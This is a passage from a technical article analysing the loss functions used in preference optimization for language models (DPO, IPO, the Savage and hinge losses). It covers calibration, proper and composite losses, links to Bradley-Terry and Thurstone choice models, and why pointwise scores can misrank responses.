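3. Pinsker's inequality states that the KL divergence between the two coins is at least $2(\eta-q)^2$. Zhang derives it from a Taylor expansion: the divergence equals $(\eta-q)^2/(2t(1-t))$ for some $t$ between $q$ and $\eta$, and $t(1-t)$ is never more than 1/4. The loss of accuracy on the pair is therefore at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the divergence.
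4. Averaging over pairs gives the theorem, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. ∎

An excess risk of 0.02 therefore allows a shortfall of at most $\sqrt{2\times0.02}=0.2$, and the actual shortfall can be anywhere from zero to about that value. If raters split 70 to 30 on every pair and the model predicts 60 to 40 in the same direction, the excess risk is about 0.02 and the shortfall is zero. If raters split 60 to 40 and the model predicts just under 50% for the majority's choice, the excess risk is again about 0.02, but the model prefers the minority's choice on every pair, so its accuracy is 0.4 when 0.6 was possible.

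Two things make the bound harder to use in practice. First, the training loss estimates $\mathcal{L}(f)$, and finding the excess also requires $\mathcal{L}^*$, the average entropy of the raters' votes, which is hard to estimate when each pair has only one label. A loss of 0.62 could be nearly optimal on contentious pairs or poor on easy ones. Second, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the minimum over all functions of two responses, and DPO may be unable to reach it, either because no score can represent the preferences or because the network is too limited. Part of the excess then remains however long training continues.

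Even a shortfall of zero has a narrow meaning for the policy. In DPO, $f$ is positive exactly when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}>\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

CPA therefore measures how often training has shifted the odds between two responses toward the preferred one, starting from the reference policy. For the preferred response to become the more likely of the two, the margin must also exceed a threshold:

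$$m>\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}.$$

Suppose that the reference policy favors the worse response nine to one and that 70% of raters prefer the better one. The logistic loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(7/3)\approx0.85$, which is positive, so a policy that minimizes the loss classifies this pair correctly for any $\beta>0$. But the policy only favors the better response if the margin exceeds a threshold that depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=1$ the threshold is about 2.2, and the policy produces the worse response almost four times as often as the better one. With $\beta=0.1$ the threshold drops to 0.22, and the same margin makes the better response about 530 times as likely as the worse one.

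Chen and colleagues (2024) found empirically that methods such as DPO often improve preference accuracy only modestly. Wills and colleagues cite this finding and suggest that the reference model's influence may be part of the reason.

CPA, like the DPO loss, also stays the same if both responses in a pair become less likely by the same factor. For this reason, Wills and colleagues do not treat a high CPA as evidence that the policy writes better responses.

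## What quantity does each loss estimate?

Calibration guarantees only that the output minimizing the conditional risk has the correct sign. Its size also matters because DPO-type methods treat the output as a reward gap, and a gap of 0.4 produces a different policy from a gap of 0.85. Each loss has its own link, the function that maps the preference probability $\eta$ to this minimizer. The link determines whether the minimizer is a reward gap, a rescaled probability, or only an indication of which response is preferred. This analysis still assumes that the model can output any number for each pair.

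### Minimizing the conditional risk

If $\phi$ is differentiable, the slope of the conditional risk is zero at a minimum:

$$\eta\,\phi'(u)-(1-\eta)\,\phi'(-u)=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}=\frac{\phi'(-u)}{\phi'(u)}.$$

The left side of the second equation is the odds that a rater prefers the first response. Solving for $u$ gives the link.

For the logistic loss, $\phi'(u)=-1/(1+e^u)$ and the ratio on the right is $e^u$, so the best output is the log-odds, $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. The exponential loss has $\phi'(u)=-e^{-u}$ and a ratio of $e^{2u}$, which gives half the log-odds. The Savage loss has $\phi'(u)=-2e^u/(1+e^u)^3$ and a ratio of $e^u$, so it has the same minimizer as the logistic loss. For the squared loss, the ratio is $(1+u)/(1-u)$ and the best output is $2\eta-1$. The truncated quadratic has the same derivative as the squared loss for margins below 1, so it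 has the same minimizer whenever raters are not unanimous.

The hinge and sigmoid losses need separate treatment. The minimizer for the hinge is 1 or −1, whichever has the sign of $2\eta-1$. The sigmoid loss has the same derivative at $u$ and $-u$, so the ratio is always 1 and the equation has no solution unless $\eta=1/2$. Its minimizer is $+\infty$ or $-\infty$, again with the sign of $2\eta-1$.

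| Loss | Minimizer | At $\eta=0.7$ | At $\eta=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.847 | 2.944 |
| Exponential | $\frac12\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.424 | 1.472 |
| Savage | $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.847 | 2.944 |
| Squared (IPO) | $2\eta-1$ | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Truncated quadratic | $2\eta-1$ | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | sign of $2\eta-1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | $\pm\infty$ | $+\infty$ | $+\infty$ |

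Anyone who knows the link can recover $\eta$ from the outputs in the first five rows, but not from those in the last two. Using the wrong link gives the wrong value. For example, applying the sigmoid to the exponential loss's output of 0.424 gives 60%, when the true value is 70%.

### Proper losses and links

Statisticians met the same problem in forecasting, where they wanted scoring rules that give forecasters the lowest expected penalty for announcing the probability they believe. For preferences, let $L_1(q)$ be the loss for predicting that the first response wins with probability $q$ when it does win, and $L_0(q)$ the loss when it does not. If the true probability is $\eta$, the expected loss is $\eta L_1(q)+(1-\eta)L_0(q)$. The pair is a proper loss if $q=\eta$ minimizes this expectation for every $\eta$, and strictly proper if $q=\eta$ is always the only minimizer. Two standard examples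 are the log-loss, with $L_1(q)=-\log q$ and $L_0(q)=-\log(1-q)$, and the Brier score, with $L_1(q)=(1-q)^2$ and $L_0(q)=q^2$. Leonard Savage studied proper losses in 1971, and *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) applied his theory to the losses used in machine learning.

A model that outputs any real number also needs a way to turn it into a probability. A composite loss, in the terminology of Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, combines a proper loss with a link. They characterize the margin losses that have this form. For a differentiable $\phi$, solving the equation above for $\eta$ gives the only candidate for the inverse link:

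$$G(u)=\frac{\phi'(-u)}{\phi'(-u)+\phi'(u)}.$$

Substituting $G$ into the slope of the conditional risk gives

$$C_\eta'(u)=\big(\phi'(u)+\phi'(-u)\big)\,\big(\eta-G(u)\big).$$

If the first factor is negative, as it is for every strictly decreasing loss, and $G$ is strictly increasing, then the risk falls until $G(u)=\eta$ and rises afterwards. Applying $G$ to the risk-minimizing output therefore gives the true preference probability. The same argument proves calibration without assuming convexity. Since $G(0)=1/2$, the risk is still falling at zero when $\eta>1/2$, so every output $u\le 0$ has higher risk than some positive output.

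The formula also shows how the other losses fail. For the sigmoid loss, $G$ is 1/2 everywhere. For the hinge loss, it is 0 below −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The squared loss has $G(u)=(1+u)/2$, which is a probability only for outputs between −1 and 1; at an output of 1.5, $G$ is 1.25. The truncated quadratic loss maps every output above 1 to a probability of 1.

Strictly proper losses all have the same minimizer on the probability scale, but they penalize deviations from it differently. Buja and colleagues show that a small error increases the expected loss by about $\tfrac12\,\omega(\eta)(q-\eta)^2$, where $\omega$ is a weight function specific to the loss. Up to a constant factor, $\omega(\eta)$ is $1/(\eta(1-\eta))$ for the logistic loss, the 3/2 power of this for the exponential loss, and constant for the Brier score. The logistic loss therefore penalizes a small error near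 $\eta=0.99$ about 25 times as much as the same error near $\eta=0.5$, and the exponential loss about 127 times as much. An unrestricted model can avoid both errors, but a model that must trade off accuracy between pairs will fit those with lopsided votes more closely under these two losses than under the Brier score.

### A test for Bradley-Terry rewards

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds on a pair are the exponential of the true reward gap. The best output is therefore proportional to that gap exactly when, for some constant $c>0$ and all $u$,

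$$\frac{\phi'(-u)}{\phi'(u)}=e^{cu}.$$

For the logistic, Savage and exponential losses, the output is the reward gap divided by a constant $c$, with $c=1$ for the logistic and Savage losses and $c=2$ for the exponential loss. Multiplying the output by $c$ recovers the reward gap.

The squared loss does not recover the true gaps, and rescaling its outputs does not fix this. For true gaps of 1, 2 and 3, its best outputs are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91. It compresses large gaps far more than small ones because its best output, $2\eta-1$, can never exceed 1, however much better one response is.

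How many losses pass? Buzas (2023), in *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression*, describes all the decreasing ones. They are the losses with

$$\phi'(u)=-e^{-cu/2}\,g(u),$$

where $g$ is any positive function with $g(-u)=g(u)$. In the ratio $\phi'(-u)/\phi'(u)$ the two values of $g$ cancel and leave $e^{cu}$. With $c=1$, a constant $g$ gives the exponential loss in the form $e^{-u/2}$, $g(u)=1/(2\cosh(u/2))$ gives the logistic loss, and $g(u)=1/(4\cosh^3(u/2))$ gives the Savage loss. So there are infinitely many losses that recover Bradley-Terry rewards, and $g$ controls how much attention each pays to pairs with large outputs.

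The family $\phi_r(m)=1/(1+e^m)^r$ includes the sigmoid loss ($r=1$) and the Savage loss ($r=2$). Its derivative ratio $\phi_r'(-u)/\phi_r'(u)$ is $e^{(r-1)u}$, which equals the odds at the optimum when $r>1$, so the best output is the log-odds divided by $r-1$. As $r$ approaches 1, this output grows without bound in magnitude whenever the log-odds are nonzero, and at $r=1$ the loss recovers only the sign of the log-odds.

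### The Savage loss as a Brier score

The usual way to design a classifier is to choose a loss and then work out its link and its lowest conditional risk. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, reversed the order. They choose a concave function $H$ for the lowest conditional risk and an inverse link $G$, subject to the symmetry conditions $H(q)=H(1-q)$ and $G(-u)=1-G(u)$, and then compute the loss from

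$$\phi(u)=H(q)+(1-q)\,H'(q),\qquad q=G(u).$$

They took $H(q)=q(1-q)$, the lowest risk of the Brier score, and the sigmoid as the inverse link. Since $H'(q)=1-2q$,

$$\phi(u)=q(1-q)+(1-q)(1-2q)=(1-q)^2=\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)^2=\frac{1}{(1+e^u)^2}.$$

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos named their loss after Savage. Their version has $e^{2u}$ in the denominator, so the output that minimizes the expected loss is half the log-odds. Tang and colleagues dropped the 2 when they proposed the loss for preference optimization, so it estimates the full log-odds and its outputs are directly comparable with those of DPO.

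IPO's squared loss is based on the same proper loss as the Savage loss, the Brier score. With $q=(1+u)/2$, the squared loss $(1-u)^2$ equals $4(1-q)^2$, which is four times the Brier score. The Savage loss and IPO therefore penalize probability estimates in the same way but differ in how they convert an output to a probability. Buja and colleagues remarked in 2005 that the Brier score, usually combined with a linear link, would make more sense with the logistic link.

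The change of link makes the Savage loss non-convex. Tang and colleagues state that every loss in their table recovers the correct sign of a preference, citing a Bayes-consistency theorem that requires convexity. The theorem therefore does not cover the Savage loss, but their conclusion still holds for it because the loss is calibrated.

### What losing convexity costs

Although the Savage loss is nonconvex, its conditional risk for a single pair has only one local minimum. When several pairs depend on the same parameters, the total risk may have several local minima, because a sum of functions with one local minimum each can have more than one.

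Suppose a model has one parameter $w$, and its margins are $w$ on six labeled pairs and $-10w$ on a seventh. The total Savage loss is $6\phi(w)+\phi(-10w)$. At $w=0$ the loss is 1.75 and increases with $w$, so gradient descent starting there lowers $w$ and stops near −0.065, where the loss is 1.72 and six of the seven pairs are in the wrong order. A large positive $w$ would put those six pairs in the right order and bring the loss close to 1, but gradient descent does not get there because the loss first rises to about 2.0 as $w$ increases from 0.

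On the same data, the logistic loss has a single minimum near $w=-0.08$, where the model also misorders six pairs. Convexity guarantees that training can find this minimum, but minimizing the loss does not necessarily minimize the number of errors.

A bounded loss also has a small gradient on the pairs the model gets most wrong. At a margin of −5, the slope of the logistic loss is −0.99, while that of the Savage loss is −0.013. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, the model may never correct the error. The problem is smaller at the start of preference optimization, because the policy usually starts as a copy of the reference and every margin is therefore zero. The Savage loss has a slope of −0.25 there, close to its steepest value of −0.30.

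Buja and colleagues note that the weights in Newton's method can become negative when the loss is not convex in the output. They keep the weights nonnegative by averaging over the labels that the current model predicts.

Much of the guarantee that convexity provides does not carry over to language models. The logistic loss is convex in the margin, but the margin is a complicated function of the network's weights, and the total loss is not convex in the weights. The available experiments do not suggest that the nonconvex Savage loss is especially hard to train with. In Tang and colleagues' summarization experiments, its trade-off between win rate and KL divergence was similar to that of the convex losses, though the best $\beta$ varied. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos found that boosting with the Savage loss converged in fewer iterations than three standard boosting algorithms, but boosting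 builds a classifier in small steps, which is very different from fine-tuning a network.

### When raters do not follow Bradley-Terry

One way to explain disagreement among raters is that each perceives the reward of a response plus some random noise, and picks the response that seems better. Then $\eta$ is the probability that the difference in noise does not outweigh the reward gap. Noise with a Gumbel distribution leads to the Bradley-Terry model. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had assumed normal noise in the 1920s. With a suitable choice of units his model is

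$$\eta=\Phi\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Suppose that raters follow Thurstone's model and that training uses the logistic loss. For reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3, the preference probabilities are 0.841, 0.977 and 0.9987, and the outputs that minimize the expected loss are the log-odds, 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61. The sigmoid of each output is the correct probability, because the logistic loss is strictly proper however the labels were generated. But the outputs don't equal the reward gaps, and multiplying them by a constant can't fix this, because the ratio of output to gap rises from 1.67 to 2.20. If A is one unit better than B and B is one unit better than C, the outputs for the two steps add up to 3.34, but the output for A against C is 3.76.

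A separate reward model could correct this afterwards by computing $\Phi^{-1}(\sigma(u))$. DPO-type methods have no such step, because the output already is a difference of log-ratios and sets the policy directly. Getting the right gap there requires a different loss. Buzas's characterization works for any symmetric distribution $G$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{\phi'(-u)}{\phi'(u)}=\frac{G(u)}{1-G(u)}.$$

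One solution for $G=\Phi$ is the maximum-likelihood loss, $-\log\Phi(m)$. It penalizes bad mistakes much more heavily than DPO's logistic loss. At a margin of −5, it equals 15.1, compared with 5.0 for the logistic loss. Buzas also obtains the squared loss from this recipe, with $G$ uniform between −1 and 1. IPO's loss therefore recovers true reward gaps if preference probabilities rise linearly with the gap, $\eta=(1+\text{gap})/2$, which requires that no two responses differ in reward by more than one unit.

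In practice it is hard to tell whether raters follow Thurstone's model or Bradley and Terry's, because the normal and logistic curves, with the right scale, differ by less than one percentage point everywhere. The rewards the two models imply diverge mainly for pairs on which almost everyone agrees, where the estimate depends on a handful of labels.

### Separating the loss from the choice model

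Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DPO Unchained* that DPO's logistic loss and Bradley-Terry choice model can each be replaced by many alternatives, in any combination. The usual derivation of DPO, which starts from Bradley-Terry and arrives at the logistic loss, suggests instead that every choice model needs its own loss. Their argument combines proper losses with stochastic choice theory, which studies how the probabilities of people's choices relate to underlying values.

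On the side of human choice, they start from axioms developed by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, and prove that raters who satisfy their version of these axioms choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$F\big(v(x,y_1)-v(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $v$ gives each response a value, $F$ is strictly increasing, and $F(z)+F(-z)\le1$. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone both have this form, with equality. If the sum is below 1, the remainder is the probability that raters abstain because they find the two responses impossible to compare. A dataset that keeps only completed choices does not record this. If 50% choose $y_1$, 20% choose $y_2$ and 30% abstain, the labels show a majority of 71%.

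The result depends on several assumptions. Raters must also be able to face lotteries, which show them one of two responses at random, and their choice probabilities must average accordingly. This assumption replaces an older axiom that would require a continuum of responses. Other axioms limit abstention. For example, if raters can always choose between A and B and between A and C, and prefer A both times, they must also be able to choose between B and C. The most restrictive axiom is monotonicity. If people prefer A to B at least as strongly as D to E, and B to C at least as strongly as E to F, they must prefer A to C at least as strongly as D to F. Differences between numbers satisfy this axiom, which rules out majorities that run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

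On the side of the loss, the main theorem requires only that $\phi$ be strictly decreasing. For any such $\phi$ and any strictly increasing $G$ with values between 0 and 1, Zhou and colleagues construct a strictly proper loss $(L_1,L_0)$ with

$$\phi(-u)=L_0\big(G(u)\big).$$

Here $L_0(q)=\phi(-G^{-1}(q))$, and $L_1$ follows from the properness condition $L_1'(q)=-\frac{1-q}{q}L_0'(q)$. This construction works for the logistic, exponential, Savage and sigmoid losses. It fails for the squared loss, which rises beyond a margin of 1, and for the hinge and truncated quadratic losses, which are flat there. The loss $\phi$ need not be convex, because properness concerns where the expected loss is minimized as a function of the probability $q$, which must be at $q=\eta$. Changing $G$, the function that maps the model's score to $q$, can make $\phi$ non-convex without moving that minimum.

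The theorem has limited implications for training because the construction matches $\phi$ with only one of the two parts of a proper loss, $L_0$ and $L_1$. For the sigmoid loss with Bradley-Terry raters, $\phi(-u)=\sigma(u)=q$, so $L_0(q)=q$, and the construction gives $L_1(q)=q-\log q$. This pair is strictly proper because its expected loss, $q-\eta\log q$, has its minimum at $q=\eta$. But preference optimization applies the same $\phi$ to the margin whichever response wins, so when the first response wins, the training loss is $\phi(u)=1-q$ instead of $q-\log q$. Minimizing the training loss sends the output to infinity, so the preference probability cannot be recovered from it.

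The training loss is proper only if $\phi$ matches both halves of the proper loss, which requires $G(u) = \phi'(-u)/(\phi'(-u)+\phi'(u))$. The theorem therefore shows that, for any choice model, a strictly decreasing $\phi$ is part of some proper loss. It does not show that training with $\phi$ recovers the choice model's probabilities or rewards.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a non-convex loss. It equals $e^{-m}$ for margins above $\log(2/a)$ and $a-\tfrac{a^2}{4}e^{m}$ below, so it follows the exponential loss until a pair is badly misordered and then levels off at $a$. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with this loss and had another language model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the model trained with the new loss won 44.6% of comparisons with $a=10$, 54.5% with $a=6$ and 53.0% with $a=3$. These are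 small differences from few runs, and the baseline was not DPO's logistic loss.

In the Bradley-Terry test, this loss's ratio $\phi'(-u)/\phi'(u)$ is $e^{2u}$ for small outputs but never exceeds $a^2/4$. The best output is therefore half the log-odds when the majority is below a certain limit, and infinite above it. The limit is 69% for $a=3$, 90% for $a=6$, and 96% for $a=10$. The better scores for $a=6$ and $a=3$ thus came from versions that recover rewards over a narrower range, which suggests that recovering Bradley-Terry rewards and writing better answers are at least partly separate goals.

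Adding a target margin has a milder effect. SimPO, a variant of DPO, subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the margin inside the logistic loss, and Zhou and colleagues show that their framework covers this too. The ratio becomes $(1+e^{u-\gamma})/(1+e^{-u-\gamma})$, which is no longer exponential. With $\gamma=1$, a true Bradley-Terry gap of 0.1 produces an output of about 0.19, and a gap of 5 produces an output of about 6, so the margin stretches small gaps proportionally more than large ones.

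### Leaving the link unknown

If nobody knows which choice model raters follow, another option is to estimate the link from the data. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes that

$$\eta=F\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

for an unknown cumulative distribution function $F$ and an unknown reward. Economists know this as a single-index model: one number, the reward gap, summarizes everything about the pair that affects the choice.

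Such data do not determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and stretching $F$ by a factor of two leaves all probabilities unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt also leaves them unchanged, as with Bradley-Terry. Kallus specifies how far the policy may move from the reference instead of fixing $\beta$ in advance, so scaling the reward has no effect on the final policy.

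It may seem that an unknown $F$ would hide much more than the scale. If two sets of reward gaps both explain the data, one could be any increasing function $h$ of the other, with $F$ absorbing the difference. What rules this out is that gaps add up. For three responses, the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, and this must hold in both sets, so

$$h(s+t)=h(s)+h(t).$$

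If the gaps take a rich enough range of values, the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines through the origin, $h(s)=ks$. The gaps are then determined up to scale, even though the link is unknown. This argument does not apply when each prompt has only two possible responses, because there are no gaps to add.

Kallus develops three methods. The first maximizes the likelihood jointly over policies and links. The second plugs in an estimate of a regression related to the link, constructed so that small errors in the estimate have little effect on the policy. The third avoids estimating the link by ranking labeled pairs against each other. This gives a simple variant of DPO that trains on pairs of pairs but can use the data less efficiently. All three methods assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that the data cover the responses the reference policy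 can produce.

This approach drops DPO's sigmoid but keeps the reward difference, and it needs the same $F$ for every prompt. If raters are noisier on difficult questions than on easy ones, the same reward difference produces majorities of different sizes, and a single $F$ cannot fit both.

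## Why is calibration not enough when every response gets one score?

A calibrated loss orders a pair correctly if the model's output on that pair can vary freely. Reward models and DPO give each response one score and predict the preference in a pair from the difference between its two scores, so their outputs on different pairs depend on each other. Four responses to a prompt form six pairs, but the scores of three responses relative to the fourth determine all six differences.

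For any three responses, score differences satisfy

$$u(y_1,y_2)+u(y_2,y_3)+u(y_3,y_1)=0.$$

Wills and colleagues also prove the converse. If an output $u(y,y')$ changes sign when the two responses swap places, and sums to zero around every triangle, then it is a difference of scores. The score of each response can be defined as $s(y)=u(y,y_0)$, where $y_0$ is any fixed response. The triangle $y, y', y_0$ then gives $u(y,y')=s(y)-s(y')$. They point out that any loss can be tested by checking whether its best outputs on each pair sum to zero around every triangle.

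Consider three responses with Bradley-Terry rewards 2, 1 and 0. If each response gets one score, the outputs for the two adjacent pairs must add up to the output for the outer pair. The best outputs under the logistic loss are the reward gaps, which do add up ($1+1=2$). Under the squared loss, the best outputs are 0.46 for each adjacent pair and 0.76 for the outer pair, so the sum is 0.16 too large. Under the hinge loss, all three are 1, so the sum is 1 too large. No scores can therefore produce the best output for all three pairs at once under the squared or hinge loss. Minimizing either loss leads to a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and calibration does not determine the signs of the score differences in that compromise.

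Tang and colleagues state their calibration result for a model that takes both responses as input. They only conjecture that "some of the results will transfer to pointwise reward models in practice", for instance when the Bradley-Terry model is approximately right. But even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, some calibrated losses lead pointwise models to rank responses incorrectly.

### Four responses and three comparisons

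This example is an original calculation, not a published result. Four responses have true rewards $a=2.1$, $b=2$, $c=1$ and $d=0$. Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, data are unlimited, and the dataset compares $a$ with $d$, $b$ with $c$, and $c$ with $d$ equally often. The better response wins 89.1% of the comparisons between $a$ and $d$, and 73.1% for each of the other two pairs.

These three pairs contain no triangle, so scores can reach the best output on each of them. With the score of $d$ set to zero:

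- The logistic loss has its best outputs at the log-odds, which are 2.1, 1 and 1. So $c=1$, $b=1+1=2$ and $a=2.1$, the true rewards.
- The squared loss has its best outputs at $2\eta-1$, which are 0.782, 0.462 and 0.462. So $c=0.462$, $b=0.462+0.462=0.924$ and $a=0.782$.
- The hinge loss has its best output at 1 on every pair. So $c=1$, $b=1+1=2$ and $a=1$.

The squared and hinge losses both rank $b$ above $a$, although 52.5% of raters prefer $a$. This happens because $a$'s score comes from one comparison, whose best output cannot exceed 1, while $b$'s score is the sum of the outputs from two comparisons. Only log-odds add correctly along such a chain of comparisons.

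This can happen even when the two rewards are not close. With the same three comparisons, the squared loss ranks $b$ first until the true reward of $a$ exceeds 3.23, at which point 77% of raters would prefer $a$ to $b$. Under the hinge loss, $a$ scores 1 no matter how high its true reward is.

Since the data never compare $a$ with $b$, it may seem that the missing comparison is to blame. But the logistic loss finds the right order from the same data, and adding the missing comparisons in small numbers does not help the other two losses. Let each of the pairs $a$-$b$, $a$-$c$ and $b$-$d$ appear $w$ times as often as each of the original three. Write $w_{ij}$ for the frequency of a pair and $t_{ij}=2\eta_{ij}-1$ for the best output of the squared loss on it. Setting the derivative of the expected squared loss to zero gives

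$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,(s_j+t_{ij})}{\sum_j w_{ij}}.$$

Each response's score is thus an average, over its opponents, of the opponent's score plus $t_{ij}$. With $d$ fixed at zero, this gives three linear equations. The hinge loss leads to a small linear program.

| Loss | $w$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Order of $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | any | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | correct |
| Squared | 0 | 0.782 | 0.924 | 0.462 | reversed |
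| Squared | 0.1 | 0.805 | 0.868 | 0.428 | reversed |
| Squared | 1 | 0.834 | 0.795 | 0.376 | correct |
| Hinge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | reversed |
| Hinge | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | reversed |
| Hinge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | tied |

The squared loss reverses $a$ and $b$ until $w$ reaches about 0.33. The hinge loss reverses them until $w$ reaches about 0.20 and then ties them, even when all six pairs are equally common. The truncated quadratic loss gives the same scores as the squared loss in every row, because the two differ only at margins above 1 and no score difference here is that large.

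An evaluation on the same kind of data would hardly detect the error. With $w=0.1$, comparisons of $a$ and $b$ make up 3% of the data, and ordering the two incorrectly raises the error rate on those comparisons by only 0.05, so minimizing the squared loss leads to about 1.5 avoidable errors per thousand comparisons overall. This is within the bound from the ψ-transform, which allows up to 43 per thousand because the best scores have a squared risk 0.0019 above what an unrestricted pair function could reach. Scores can therefore be highly accurate on the comparisons in the data and still misorder a pair that rarely appears there, and a policy trained on the scores may have to choose between those two responses.

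Longer chains make the problem worse. Three steps of reward 1 add up to 1.39 under the squared loss, more than any response can score through direct comparisons with $d$ alone. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that under IPO, a label in favor of a response pulls its margin toward 1 even if the margin would otherwise be larger. If the response at the top of this chain beats $d$ in a direct comparison, the new label lowers its score relative to $d$.

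### Drawing both responses from one distribution

The squared loss orders $a$ and $b$ correctly when all pairs are equally common, and this is an instance of a general result. Suppose that each comparison draws two responses independently from the same distribution $\mu$, for example by sampling twice from one language model, and that $\mu$ gives every response positive probability. The condition for the best score of $y$ is then

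$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[s(y)-s(y')-(2\eta(y,y')-1)\big]=0.$$

The average of $s(y')$ is the same for every $y$, so

$$s(y)=2B(y)+\text{constant},\qquad B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\eta(y,y')\big].$$

$B(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random opponent, called the Borda score after a voting rule. Minimizing the squared loss therefore recovers the Borda score up to scale and shift. Tang and colleagues state the result without the factor of 2. That factor doesn't change the ranking, but it does change the policy, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

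So far the derivation has not used the Bradley-Terry model. If the model holds, then

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))\big],$$

which increases with $r^*(y)$, because a response with a higher reward has a better chance against every opponent. The squared loss is therefore rank-preserving under this sampling scheme. In the four-response example with $\mu$ uniform, the Borda scores of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 0.667, 0.647, 0.437 and 0.249, counting a response drawn against itself as half a win.

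It matters that both responses come from the *same* distribution. Suppose instead that each comparison takes one response from each of two language models. One model writes $c$ 90% of the time and $a$ 10%, and the other writes $d$ 90% of the time and $b$ 10%. The draws are independent, but $a$ is mostly compared with $d$, and $b$ with $c$. The squared loss then gives $a$ a score of 0.80 and $b$ a score of 0.90, so it reverses their order again. Comparing a strong model with a weak one can easily produce data like this.

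The logistic loss also ranks by Borda score when both responses come from one distribution, because its condition for the best score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(s(y)-s(y'))\big]=B(y),$$

and the left side increases with $s(y)$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states this result for unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. With Bradley-Terry preferences it adds nothing new, since the solution is $r^*$ itself, but it becomes important when preferences do not fit that model.

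### Independently drawn winners and losers

Bradley-Terry is usually an assumption about raters, but it can also follow from how a dataset is built. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the joint distribution of prompts, winners and losers, without assuming anything about how people choose. They ask how often $y$ wins among all comparisons of $y$ with $y'$.

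Suppose that for each prompt the winner comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the loser, independently, from a distribution $p_-$. The pair appears with $y$ as the winner in proportion to $p_+(y)\,p_-(y')$, and with $y'$ as the winner in proportion to $p_+(y')\,p_-(y)$. Hence

$$\eta(y,y')=\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')+p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}-\log\frac{p_+(y')}{p_-(y')}\right).$$

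This is a Bradley-Terry model with reward $\log(p_+/p_-)$, because independence makes the odds split into one factor for each response, as Bradley-Terry requires. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that for any preferences that follow Bradley-Terry, some distribution with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities. Pairs may appear at different frequencies in that distribution than in the original data, so winners and losers in ordinary Bradley-Terry data need not be independent, and they usually aren't when a rater chooses between two random responses.

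A developer who takes winners from a strong model and losers from a weak one satisfies the independence condition by design. The logistic loss then recovers $\log(p_+/p_-)$, which measures how much more likely the strong model is to write a response than the weak one. This score ranks responses by quality only if better responses have higher ratios.

Best-of-$N$ sampling is a case where it does. In the version that is easiest to analyze, a developer draws $N$ responses from a base distribution, keeps the best as the winner, and draws the loser separately from the same base distribution. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that the logistic loss recovers a rank-preserving reward, provided that no two responses have equal rewards. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response is no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability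 that it is strictly worse. All $N$ draws must be no better than $y$, and not all of them strictly worse, so

$$p_+(y)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N,\qquad p_-(y)=F(y)-F^-(y).$$

Their ratio is the average slope of the curve $t^N$ between $F^-(y)$ and $F(y)$. The curve gets steeper as $t$ increases, so better responses have higher ratios.

The gaps between these rewards depend on the base distribution and on $N$, not on the true gaps. If the four responses from the example are equally likely and $N=4$, their learned rewards are 1.01, 0.02, −1.45 and −4.16. The learned gap between $a$ and $b$ is 0.99, but the true gap is 0.1.

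In practice, developers usually take the loser from the same $N$ candidates as the winner, either at random or by picking the worst. The loser then depends on the winner, and the better response in a pair always wins. No finite Bradley-Terry rewards can represent this, and the logistic loss keeps falling as the reward gaps grow. Pukdee and colleagues therefore consider a convex class of bounded reward functions. With a random loser, the average squared difference between the learned margins and those from the version with an independent loser is at most a constant divided by $N-1$. When the loser is the worst candidate, the bound shrinks exponentially in $N$. They conclude that the learned reward approximately recovers the true ranking. Because the bound is an average over the data, it still allows errors on pairs that rarely appear there.

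### The same problem in AUC optimization

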